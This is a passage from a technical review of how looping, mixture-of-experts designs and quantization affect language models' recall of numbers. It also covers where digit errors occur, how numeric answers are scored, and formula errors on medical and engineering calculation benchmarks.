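The Ouro team used Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies to test whether running a model's layers repeatedly lets it store more facts. They trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on 20,000 to 500,000 people, showing each person's facts 1,000 times. Models that ran their layers once and models that ran them four times both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with one, four and eight loops in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, and the total amount stored again matched across loop counts at every model size.

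A looped model can therefore store as many facts as an ordinary model that takes up the same memory. It stores far fewer than an ordinary model of the same depth and width, because a block that runs four times has only a quarter of the layer weights. At 2 bits per parameter, Ouro 1.4B could hold at most 2.8 billion bits of facts, however many times it loops.

### Combining stored facts

Extra loops do help when a model has to combine things it has already learned. In one of the Ouro team's tests, the model computes nested sums, differences and products modulo 23, where counting returns to 0 after 22. It must give the result without writing out any steps. The table shows accuracy in percent on expressions of three lengths.

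| Distinct layers | Passes | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

The looped models and the 12-layer model all do the same amount of computation. On the longest expressions, the model that runs three layers four times scores 57 points higher than the model with 12 distinct layers. Each figure is the best of three runs, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The models calculate their numerical answers, so the test doesn't measure recall of dates or doses.

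Another test used questions about 500 invented people linked by 20 kinds of relation, and each answer required combining three facts in sequence. Six-layer models needed fewer training examples when they ran their layers two or four times instead of once. With four loops, they also did better than an ordinary 24-layer model that used the same amount of computation, although the team notes that chance or poor tuning may have worsened the 24-layer model's results.

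The Ouro team suggests that looping helps because the model can return to its stored facts. To name the teacher of Ann's instructor, a model must first recall the instructor and then that person's teacher. If an ordinary model stores the second fact in an early layer, the computation has already passed that layer by the time the model identifies the instructor. A looped model uses the same weights again on its next pass, so it can still retrieve the fact.

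Massoli and colleagues found evidence for this in a model that loops through its four layers six times to follow chains of stored facts. The intermediate answers became detectable in its signals in the right order. In chains of ten facts, they replaced the part of the signal representing one intermediate answer with the corresponding part from another chain. When they did this at the start of loops two to five, the model gave the final answer that followed from the replacement in 79–97% of cases, compared with 10–21% after a random change of the same size.

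### The released models

The two Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, use four loops, and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The table compares their percentage scores with those of ordinary Qwen3 models. MATH500 is a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.5 | 70.3 | 25.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.2 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
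| Ouro 2.6B | 74.6 | 81.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6 | 83.1 | 62.3 |

Ouro 1.4B beats the 4B Qwen model on both mathematics tests but trails it by 6 points on MMLU, which depends more on facts. Looping may not be the only reason, because Ouro's later training stages included a lot of mathematics.

None of the 12 tests in this comparison measures closed-book recall with written answers. Li's line predicts a score of 27% for an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters and 34% for one with 4 billion. If looping adds no facts, Ouro 1.4B should score close to 27% on Li's questions, a test anyone could run.

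The Ouro team also compared MMLU accuracy by subject after one loop and after four. Accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics, but only from 36% to 39% in global facts, where many questions ask for a statistic. The team takes this as a sign that loops help reasoning much more than knowledge. That interpretation fits less well with the gains in high school geography, from 44% to 82%, and in government and politics, from 39% to 80%, since both subjects rely heavily on memorized facts. The comparison is a poor way to separate knowledge from reasoning because a model trained to use four loops may not have finished processing the question after one.

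### The cost at equal computation

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) varied the number of distinct weights while keeping computation nearly constant. Their ordinary models have 20 layers. The version with four loops has eight distinct layers: two at the start, four in the middle that run four times, and two at the end.

In the largest pair, the ordinary model has 1,137 million weights and the looped one has 464 million, not counting the token embedding tables. Both were trained on the same 47 billion tokens. The table shows the average loss on the correct answers in nats per token, where lower is better.

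| Task | Ordinary | Four loops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book facts | 2.123 | 2.204 | +0.081 |
| Questions with a passage | 0.980 | 1.030 | +0.050 |
| Mathematics word problems | 1.494 | 1.522 | +0.028 |
| Variable look-ups and string puzzles | 0.802 | 0.797 | −0.005 |

Sharing weights hurts closed-book recall most. The difference of 0.081 nats means the looped model typically gives each token of the correct answer about 8% less probability. This result comes from a single pair of runs, but smaller models trained three times each also recalled facts less well as sharing increased. The smaller models' differences in mathematics and puzzles were within the variation between runs, so these experiments don't show that looping improves reasoning.

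The loss of recall is also smaller than the number of missing weights would suggest. Schwethelm and colleagues count the four shared layers, run r times, as equivalent to 4 × r^φ ordinary layers. If φ were 0, extra passes would add nothing and the looped model would perform like one with eight layers. If φ were 1, it would match the 20-layer model. For closed-book facts they estimate φ at 0.58, which makes the looped model equivalent to

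4 + 4 × 4^0.58 ≈ 13 layers.

For questions with a passage, φ is 0.71, equivalent to about 15 layers, though the margins of error overlap.

Extra passes help recall here even though they added no capacity in the biography experiments, possibly because these models had not reached their storage capacity. The Ouro team's biography models saw each fact 1,000 times, so storage was the main limit. Ordinary text mentions many facts only a few times, and extra computation might help a model learn more from each mention. The loss also improves when a model only narrows down the answer, for example to the right century, so the benefit for exact years could be smaller than the average suggests. The experiments don't test either possibility.

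### Many weights, few of them used

A mixture-of-experts model stores many weights but uses only a few for each token, the reverse of a looped model. Each layer has many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts. A small router scores the experts for the current token, runs the highest-scoring few, and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, about 22 billion of which are active for each token. Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, while active parameters influence how much it computes, according to *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026).

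Among the mixture-of-experts models that Li tested, total parameters predicted factual accuracy better than active parameters did, with an R-squared of 0.67 compared with 0.41. The accuracy measure covered facts in general, not only years, and the models also differed in their training text.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) provide a more controlled comparison in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained their own models on the same 125 billion tokens, varying the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256. When they added experts but kept the number of active ones fixed, TriviaQA scores kept rising, while GSM8K scores could stop improving or even fall. Increasing the number of active parameters lowered the best loss models reached on mathematics problems, but not on TriviaQA.

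Computation explains only part of the mathematics results. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the models with the most experts may also have been trained on too little text for their number of parameters.

A comparison in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows how much memory the extra weights can take. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, used about 70 gigabytes, while the ordinary Qwen3-4B used about 17. The larger model solved 240 of 256 GSM8K problems and the smaller one 237. The comparison did not test recall, but Li's line predicts a much wider gap, with 48% for the larger model and 34% for the smaller one.

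These results suggest that recall depends mainly on how many distinct weights a model stores, while reasoning depends more on how much computation it does. This is only a tendency, because extra passes recovered part of the lost recall in the looped models at equal computation. On a device with little memory, looping can get more reasoning from the same weights, but it is unlikely to add many exact dates. A mixture-of-experts model can store more dates, but it needs more memory than such a device has.

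### Birth dates, loop by loop

None of these experiments measures recall of real years, doses or quantities separately. Massoli and colleagues came closest by tracking invented birth dates separately from universities, employers and other attributes. Their models ran an 11-layer block four or eight times. After each loop, a small added decoder estimated how many bits of each fact were readable from the internal signals.

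A full birth date takes 16 bits. In a model with four loops that had learned facts about 20,000 people, about 12 bits were readable after the first loop and 15.6 after the third. With 100,000 people, only 0.6 bits were readable after the first loop, but nearly all were readable after the last. Birth dates became readable no more slowly than the other attributes. However, the model was given the correct earlier parts of the date before predicting the next part, which is easier than recalling a whole date.

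Averaged over five attributes, about 96% of the bits were readable in the final models, yet the models gave exactly the right value only about 80% of the time. A small shortfall in stored information can therefore cause many errors in exact recall.

The delay depended on how the models were trained. Nearly all the bits were readable after the first loop when training scored the output of every loop, instead of only the last, and gave each loop its own output adjustment. Recalling a single fact therefore doesn't require the extra loops.

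The difference matters if a looped model saves time by stopping once its confidence is high enough. Massoli and colleagues tried stopping as soon as the average probability of the predicted tokens reached 50%. Models trained only on the last loop's output, with 100,000 people to remember, stopped after about 1.2 loops and were right only 1–4% of the time. Their confidence reached the threshold before they had retrieved the fact. Confidence was far more reliable in the models trained on every loop's output. Of about 70,000 answers that those models still got wrong after their last loop, only seven ever reached a confidence of 99%.

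## Which digits are wrong, and how to score them

Even a small shortfall in stored information can cause many wrong answers, as it did in the looped models. A wrong numerical answer, such as a date, may be off by one year or by several centuries, but a count of correct answers doesn't distinguish between the two. To find out what goes wrong in compressed models, we need to look at which digits are wrong and how large the error is.

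### How a model writes a number

Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, split numbers in different ways. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so it writes the year 1847 in four steps. Llama 3, like GPT-4 and other large models from the same period, has a token for every number from 0 to 999 (Levy and Geva, 2024, *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*). Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, but Llama 3 uses fixed groups of up to three digits for numbers (Ni, 2026, *Numeracy in Large Language Models*). Tokenizers work from left to right, so Llama 3 splits 1847 into 184 and 7. A comma moves the boundary, so 1,847 becomes 1, a comma and 847.

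The position of the token boundary affects which errors are likely. Once Llama 3 has written 184, the decade is settled, and a wrong final digit puts the year off by seven at most. Mistral needs three correct steps to write 184.

Suppose a model writes a four-digit number one digit at a time, and each digit has a 90% chance of being right. The chance that the whole number is right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

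If compression lowers the chance of getting each digit right from 90% to 80%, the chance of getting all four right falls by about 25 points, from 66% (0.9⁴) to 41% (0.8⁴). These rates are hypothetical.

The calculation assumes that every digit is equally hard and that errors in different digits are independent, but real errors may cluster. If each position in a four-digit number is right 90% of the time, the share of correct numbers could range from 60%, if every wrong number has exactly one wrong digit, to 90%, if every wrong number has all four digits wrong.

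Equal difficulty is also unrealistic for years, since the first digit is nearly always 1 or 2 and general knowledge often supplies the century. If a model's chances of getting the four digits right are 100%, 95%, 85% and 81%, each given that the earlier digits are right, it gets the whole year right about 65% of the time, and 86% of its wrong answers have the right century. A model with a 90% chance on every digit would have almost the same accuracy, but only 45% of its wrong answers would have the right century.

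Picking the right one of 1,000 three-digit groups is harder than picking the right one of ten digits, so we can't assume that a three-digit token has the same 90% chance of being right as a single digit. The 81% chance of getting two such tokens right depends on that assumption, so it isn't evidence that three-digit tokens are safer.

### Wrong digits in calculations

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 problems that each added seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most wrong totals differed from the right one by a multiple of 10 or 100. Across problems with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors changed a single digit, and often not the last one. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. The answer 633 has two correct digits but is 200 too low.

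Llama 3 writes each of these totals as one token, so the errors can't come from writing the digits one by one. Levy and Geva trained small added networks to read numbers from the model's internal signals. These networks recovered the full number 91% of the time when they read each digit separately, but less than 1% of the time when they read the value as a whole. Levy and Geva also altered the signal for a single digit, such as to turn 375 into 325. The output changed exactly as intended in 10–15% of cases and came close in about half. The model therefore seems to use the separate digits, though perhaps alongside another representation.

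Storing a number as separate digits protects it against small disturbances. If a model held 120 as a single magnitude, a 1% error could turn it into 121, but a digit changes only if the disturbance is large enough to flip it. However, the hundreds digit can flip as easily as the units digit. Compression also disturbs a model's internal signals, so it might leave most numbers intact and put a few off by exactly 100. This is an inference, because the experiment tested calculation, not recall, in an uncompressed model. That model is also old. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, and the leading ones solved addition almost perfectly.

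Another experiment on calculation suggests which digits a model writes when it is unsure. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) built problems whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. The digit 1 should therefore have made up 10% of the digits in Mistral 7B's answers, but it often made up more than 12%. The first wrong digit was even more skewed toward small values. Training text has a similar skew. Under Benford's law, a number begins with the digit d with probability log10(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. If recall works the same way, a model that has lost the last two digits of the year 1889 will tend to give a year that is too early. It could also tend to give one that is too late, because text probably mentions recent years more often.

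Recalled years may not behave like sums. Heinzerling and Inui found that Llama 2 13B represented birth years in a form that tracked their rough size. If a bridge opened in 1847, damage to that sense of size would give near misses such as 1845 or 1850, while damage to a single digit could give 1947 or 1807. Of the 525 wrong years between 1500 and 2025, only 13 differ from 1847 in just the tens digit or just the hundreds digit. A wrong year picked at random would be one of these 2.5% of the time, so a much higher share among a compressed model's errors would point to damaged digits.

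### What is known about remembered numbers

No published study appears to have compared the size of numeric errors, or the position of the wrong digits, in numbers recalled from the weights, either before and after compression or between small and large models. Li's released answers to the questions about years could be used to compare small and large models. The closest experiments mostly test numbers that the model has just read.

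In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.4, to repeat sequences of digits. With plain instructions, every model repeated up to 20 digits perfectly, while people managed about seven on average. When told to imitate a person with limited memory, the models often gave a sequence of the right length with one or two digits changed in the middle, such as an 8 instead of a 0 in an 11-digit sequence. After one wrong digit, the next was also wrong 56% of the time, which suggests that the errors clustered. The models made these errors on request, even though they look like the result of a damaged memory. Models limited to four stored notes tended to cut the sequence short instead. The form of the error depended on its cause, so it would be risky to assume that compression produces either pattern.

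*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* compares error sizes between small and large models in the Mamba family, which keep a fixed-size summary of the text they have read. Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to rebuild the text from this summary. In news passages rebuilt from the summaries of the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the wrong numbers differed from the right ones by an average of 8.4 times the right value. For the largest model, with over a billion parameters, the average was 2.0 times. The larger models came closer in value but did not get more digits right. The typical wrong number had two wrong characters at every model size, and most wrong numbers were only two or three characters long.

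That trend is weak evidence about model size in general. On a broader collection of text, the average error for passages of the same length fell from 90 times the correct value to 3 times across the first three sizes, then rose to 54 times for the largest. A few enormous errors can dominate such an average, and the second network may have caused some of the errors. None of these results measure recall of facts stored in the weights.

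*Compress and Forget* compares models before and after quantization, but it scores numbers only as right or wrong. For words, it also examines the errors. At 4 bits, 99.8% of the wrong answers were values that the prompt had given earlier and then replaced, such as a person's previous occupation. A compressed model that mixed up stored facts in this way might give the opening year of a different bridge. That year could be far from the right one and share few digits with it, so neither damaged magnitude nor a damaged digit would explain the error.

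Near misses were common in a test of dates and durations, mostly because durations can be ambiguous, which has little to do with memory. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, gave six models 3,434 questions, many of which included the information needed to answer them. On questions about Wikipedia tables, 49% of the errors were off by exactly one. Many of the questions asked for durations, which can have more than one reasonable answer. For example, a person's birth year fixes their age in a later year only to within one. Calendar years were the answer to 18% of the table questions but made up only 6% of the off-by-one errors. Some errors on years were larger. Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, dated the racing driver Jenson Button's first championship to 2018 instead of 2009.

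### Four scoring rules on one example

Suppose the right answer is 1,847 and four models answer 1,847, 1,850, 1,947 and 7,847.

Exact match accepts only the right value, here 1,847. Relative error divides the size of the error by the right value, so an answer of 1,850 is off by 3/1,847, or 0.16%. Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer.

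The fourth rule, log-sMAPE, comes from Kreitner and colleagues and estimates the share of leading digits that are correct. It starts from a version of relative error called sMAPE,

sMAPE = |answer − right value| / (|answer| + |right value|),

and then takes

log-sMAPE = −log10(sMAPE) / M,

with a maximum of 1. M is the number of significant digits. Kreitner and colleagues set it to 15 because they tested numbers of up to 15 digits, but here it should be 4. For 1,850, sMAPE is 3/3,697, or 0.00081, and −log10(0.00081) is 3.09, so the score is 3.09/4 = 0.77.

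| Answer | Exact match | Relative error | log-sMAPE | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,847 | right | 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,850 | wrong | 0.16% | 0.77 | 2 |
| 1,947 | wrong | 5.4% | 0.39 | 1 |
| 7,847 | wrong | 325% | 0.05 | 1 |

Relative error and log-sMAPE rank the answers in the same order. Edit distance ranks 1,850 last and gives 1,947 and 7,847 the same score. That makes it a poor way to grade answers but useful for diagnosis, because an error in a single digit would produce either of those two answers.

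The log-sMAPE score measures how close two numbers are in relative terms, rather than counting matching digits. The answer 1,850 shares only its first two digits with 1,847 but scores as if about three were right. This is sensible near round numbers, since 1,999 and 2,000 are nearly equal but have no digits in common.

A few very large errors can also dominate an average. The mean relative error of the four answers is 83%, almost all of it from the answer 7,847, while the median is 2.8%. In the test by Abbood and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B gave more exact answers than any other model, but Qwen2.5 14B had the lowest average sMAPE. The Llama model made some very large errors, such as answering 0.057 days for a journey to Mars that took 418 days.

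### Matching the rule to the quantity

The best way to score a year is exact match together with the error in years. Relative error makes little sense because the calendar's starting point is arbitrary. Tests of chart reading often accept any number within 5% of the correct value, a rule that *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies to numeric answers. If the correct year is 1847, this rule accepts every year from 1755 to 1939. *EvoChart* (2024) criticizes the rule for treating 1995 and 2008 as the same answer, and *ChartQAPro* (2025) requires an exact match for years. The log-sMAPE rule has a similar flaw, since it gives an answer of 1947 more than a third of full credit when the correct year is 1847.

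The seriousness of a nine-year error depends on the subject. Abbood and colleagues also use a measure that divides the error by how far the right answers in a group typically lie from their average. The nine-year error about Jenson Button scores 5.12 because sporting careers are short. The same error would score about 0.07 for a set of bridges with opening years spread evenly from 1500 to 2025.

For a dose, the relative size of the error matters more. If the right dose is 1,847 milligrams, 1,850 is usually a harmless rounding, while 7,847 is more than four times the right dose. Whether 1,947 is acceptable depends on the drug, so each question needs its own limit. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, already sets an absolute margin, a relative margin, or an upper or lower bound for each answer. A dose test should also record the direction of each error, because sMAPE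 and log-sMAPE treat ten times the right dose and a tenth of it as equally wrong. The share of answers beyond a dangerous limit is more informative than an average. The scorer must also convert units, because an answer of 1,847 micrograms has every digit right but is a thousandth of the right dose.

A model's answer for the population of a town may differ from the reference figure only because it is rounded or comes from another census. The question should therefore give a date, and the score should allow a stated relative error. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), where 99% of the answers are numbers, reports accuracy at several tolerances. An answer of 543.1 million instead of 543 million fails at a tolerance of zero and passes at 0.1%. If compression lowered a model's accuracy on populations at zero tolerance but not at 5%, the model would have lost mainly the last digits. Log-sMAPE is also useful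 in a test that ranges from villages to countries, because it rewards the right order of magnitude without letting a few huge errors dominate the score.

### Counting refusals separately

A refusal has no error size, so every scoring rule must define how to score it. Abbood and colleagues assign an sMAPE of 100% to any answer their software can't read as a number. Under that rule, "I don't know" would score worse than 7,847, which gets 62%, although the refusal is much less likely to mislead anyone.

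Reporting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately shows changes that a single accuracy figure can obscure. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and its compressed version gives 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 refusals. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50% if refusals count as wrong, and rises to 83% if they are left out. Neither figure shows that the number of wrong answers fell from 40 to 10. The average error size should come only from questions that both versions answered, because otherwise the compressed model could appear more precise just because it refused the hardest ones.

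Refusals can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), certain dates in the instructions made Llama 3.2 3B refuse questions, and the tests scored those refusals as wrong answers. The paper recommends reporting the refusal rate alongside accuracy. A comparison of a model with its compressed copy should therefore use identical instructions, including the date.

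A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model has lost a number. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asks each question in many wordings and separates questions that a model always gets confidently wrong from those on which it refuses or expresses uncertainty, though accuracy is about zero on both. In another group, the model answers correctly for some wordings but not others. For the typical question in that group, a Gemma model was right on only 17% of wordings and a Llama model on 13%, so a test with a single wording would usually count the fact as missing. To tell whether compression has erased a number or only made it harder to retrieve, a test would have to use the same set of wordings on the original and compressed models.

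## Medical formulas and engineering problems

A wrong dose can come from a misremembered formula, a misread patient record or an arithmetic error. Compression could make any of these more likely, but only a misremembered formula is a loss of stored knowledge.

### Compressed models on medical questions

In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) quantized five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions. The results measure general medical knowledge, whereas a direct test of number recall would ask models to write doses and thresholds from memory before and after compression. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% of its score on the multiple-choice questions. At 4 bits, BioMistral-7B, which had extra medical training, lost 19.7% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian entrance exams. Three of the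 five models lost less on MedQA, which tests diagnosis, than on MedMCQA. Twagirayezu and Mitra conclude that 4-bit weights harm broad knowledge more than focused reasoning.

The MedMCQA scores are too low to support that conclusion. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%, but BioMistral scored 21.3% before quantization and 17.1% after. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 17.8% to 15.8%. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) report that the models they tested averaged 65.6% on the same question set. The software probably failed to recognize many of the answers. The MedQA results are more believable. On that test, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost less than a percentage point at 4 bits, while Med42-8B, another medical model, fell from 61.0% to 56.9%, losing 11% of its margin over guessing.

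Llama 3.1 8B's score fell more on writing replies to patients and doctors, from 49.4% to 38.0%. But each model graded its own replies, so quantization may have changed the grading as well as the replies.

Larger models seem to lose little accuracy when quantized. Warner and colleagues found almost no loss in Qwen3 30B-A3B at 8 bits and a small but consistent loss at 4 bits. Their tests include medical calculations, but this finding is for all the tests together. In one test from *Quantized Large Language Models in Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B scored 71.0% with 16-bit weights and 70.4% with 4-bit weights. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 73.2% to 55.5% at 8 bits but only to 70.5% at 4 bits. Since 4-bit rounding is coarser, the 8-bit result is more likely a fault in the test run than a loss of knowledge.

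Small differences can also come from the software that runs the model, which usually processes questions in batches. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) examined six models with fewer than two billion parameters and found that rearranging a batch changed 57–119% as many answers as 8-bit quantization did.

### One formula, three kinds of error

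MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation, gives a model a patient's notes and asks for the result of one of 55 calculators. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, describes a case that involves the Cockcroft-Gault formula. This formula estimates how quickly the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man, the result in milliliters per minute is

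(140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine).

The patient is 51 years old and weighs 49 kilograms. His creatinine level was 1.0 at an outpatient visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The question requires the emergency value, so the answer is 89 × 49 / (72 × 2.0) = 4,361 / 144 = 30.3. GLM-4.7, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the outpatient value instead. The table shows the effect of that mistake and of two hypothetical ones.

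| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.3 |
| Misread input | creatinine of 1.0 instead of 2.0 | 60.6 |
| Misremembered constant | 62 instead of 72 | 35.2 |
| Arithmetic slip | 89 × 49 = 4,261 instead of 4,361 | 29.6 |

Doctors use this figure to adjust the doses of drugs that the kidneys remove, so an estimate twice the correct value could lead to an overdose.

The result alone doesn't show the source of an error. A model that recalled the constant as 36 would also get 60.6, even if it had read the notes correctly. Some errors go undetected because MedCalc-Bench accepts any answer to a formula question within 5% of the correct one. Here the accepted range is 28.8 to 31.8, which includes the result of the arithmetic slip.

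Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, found a misremembered formula that passed in the same way. The task was to correct a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar:

127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2.

The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, using the wrong constant and failing to subtract 100 from 527. The constant 0.016 belongs to an older version of the correction, so the model may have mixed up two stored formulas. The answer was still marked correct because the 5% margin applies to the total of 137.2. The correction is only 10.2, so an answer could leave out two thirds of it and still pass. When Wang and colleagues required every step to be right, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

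### Which errors are most common?

To estimate how many errors came from each cause, Krohn-Grimberghe added the calculator's specification to the prompt, which raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a related model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the errors on this test to formula recall, 5–13 to arithmetic and 3–5 to misread inputs. These estimates are rough, because the specification also lists the values to look for and their units, so part of the gain may come from better reading. The arithmetic estimate comes from a comparison with a stronger model that had search and other tools, and that model may also have read the notes more accurately.

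Engineering problems gave a different result. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from 150 problem templates, such as finding the volume of a chemical reactor. For the paper's 2026 version, three experts read each of 137 wrong answers from four models. Calculation slips accounted for most of the errors of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B. They were also the largest category for gpt-oss-20b, but this model had the most conceptual errors of the four, including wrong formulas, wrong setups and invented information. The experts counted a slip only when no more serious category applied, so slips were probably more common than these results suggest.

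The experts read only about 19 to 40 wrong answers per model, but other experiments support the pattern. Supplying the governing equations raised gpt-oss-20b's score by 6.8 points, partly because the model left fewer answers blank. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini changed by less than 5 points. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b partly in 4-bit precision, but the model is also fairly small, so its conceptual errors can't be attributed specifically to quantization.

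Arithmetic also caused most of the errors in *The ORCA Benchmark* by Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025), which tested five large models available in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculator questions. The models answered 45–63% correctly. Rounding or precision accounted for 34.7% of the errors, calculation for 33.4% and wrong formulas for 13.4%. Invented facts accounted for 0.1%, or about one error in total.

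Both extreme figures partly reflect the scoring. An answer had to match the calculator's displayed digits, so a body mass index of 31.8 instead of 31.9 counted as a rounding error. Some factual errors fell into other categories. DeepSeek V3.2 underestimated a puppy's adult weight because its calculation put a six-week-old puppy at about 25% of its adult weight. Herambourg and colleagues classified this as a wrong assumption, a category that made up 11.8% of errors.

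The difference between the medical and engineering results may come from how common the formulas are, though none of these studies tested this. Many medical scoring systems have arbitrary point values and several versions, while the engineering problems use standard textbook equations. Small models lose rare facts before common ones, so if this explanation is right, they should lose the medical formulas first.

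### Quantization and arithmetic

Quantization can make a model give wrong numbers even when the question states every quantity needed. In *Quantization Meets Reasoning*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The table shows the Qwen models' accuracy in percent. The 4-bit columns give the range across AWQ and GPTQ.

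| Model | GSM8K, 16 bits | GSM8K, 4 bits | MATH, 16 bits | MATH, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 43.4 | 26.6–27.1 | 24.0 | 7.2–8.0 |
| 1.5B | 68.2 | 59.9–61.1 | 43.7 | 25.6–31.2 |
| 3B | 81.4 | 79.7–79.8 | 63.3 | 55.0–56.0 |
| 7B | 87.0 | 85.1–86.5 | 72.5 | 69.6–69.8 |

The smallest model lost more than a third of its score on school problems and about two thirds on competition problems. With 8-bit weights and activations, no model lost more than 2 points on either set.

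School problems supply the numbers needed for the calculation, so forgotten facts can't explain much of the lost accuracy on them. A compressed model that gives the wrong total dose may therefore still recall the right dose per kilogram.

Li and colleagues also classified the first error in each wrong solution, using five language models as judges and people to settle disagreements. When the original models failed, 59.6% of first errors were conceptual, 12.5% were errors of method and 13.0% errors of execution, such as faulty arithmetic. Method and execution errors made up larger shares among problems that only the quantized model got wrong.

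Part of this shift may come from the choice of problems. The first group contains all the problems the original models failed to solve, and the second contains only problems they solved. Gull and colleagues found that conceptual errors are rarer on easy problems, so slips would probably make up a larger share of the errors in the second group even if quantization affected every skill equally. A fairer comparison would classify the original and quantized models' errors on equally difficult problems. Still, these results show that quantized models make execution errors on problems that the original models solved.

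Li and colleagues report that a few minutes of training on 332 examples brought 4-bit models close to their original accuracy, which would suggest that rounding had impaired the skill without erasing it. However, in a more detailed comparison, the 4-bit AWQ version of Qwen2.5-3B scored 68.8% on school problems after such training, below the 79.7% in the table. The two tests may have used different settings, but the remedy needs further checking.

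### Supplying the formula and running code

Wang and colleagues' system, MedRaC, addresses two sources of error separately. It finds the relevant formula in a reference library and adds it to the prompt. The model then writes a short program, which the computer runs to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues tested MedRaC on 940 MedCalc-Bench cases, after removing 108 with faulty or outdated reference data. The models they tested differ in size, but they did not compare any model with a compressed copy.

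The table shows the percentage of cases in which every step was right. Equations produce a measurement, while scoring rules add up points for symptoms and test results. "Unaided" means the model reasoned step by step without help, and "example" means the prompt included one solved case for the same calculator.

| Model | Equations, unaided | Equations, MedRaC | Rules, unaided | Rules, example | Rules, MedRaC |
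|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 2.2 | 68.4 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 25.8 | 68.7 | 9.7 | 49.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 70.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4 | 78.4 | 26.5 | 60.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 64.4 | 43.1 | 62.2 | 51.0 |

Small models gained the most from MedRaC on equations. With it, Qwen3-4B scored 25 points higher than GPT-4o did without help, and the gap between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B shrank from 18 points to 10. But MedRaC requires a model to write working code, which Llama 3.2 3B could not do. On scoring rules, a solved example helped the Qwen models and GPT-4o more than MedRaC did, probably because the example also showed how to turn a description in the notes into points.

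The formula matters more than the code, because a program that correctly calculates the wrong formula still gives a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues removed each aid in turn from a model that scored 64.7% with both. Accuracy was 53% with only the formula and 26% with only the code. The 64.7% figure matches GPT-4o-mini's score, and that model scored 31% with neither aid, so code on its own did not help.

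The errors of Llama 3.1 8B show what each aid repairs. One answer can contain several errors.

| Type of error | Neither aid | Code only | Formula only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 757 | 776 | 211 | 170 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 91 | 318 | 74 |
| Misread value | 301 | 416 | 213 | 237 |
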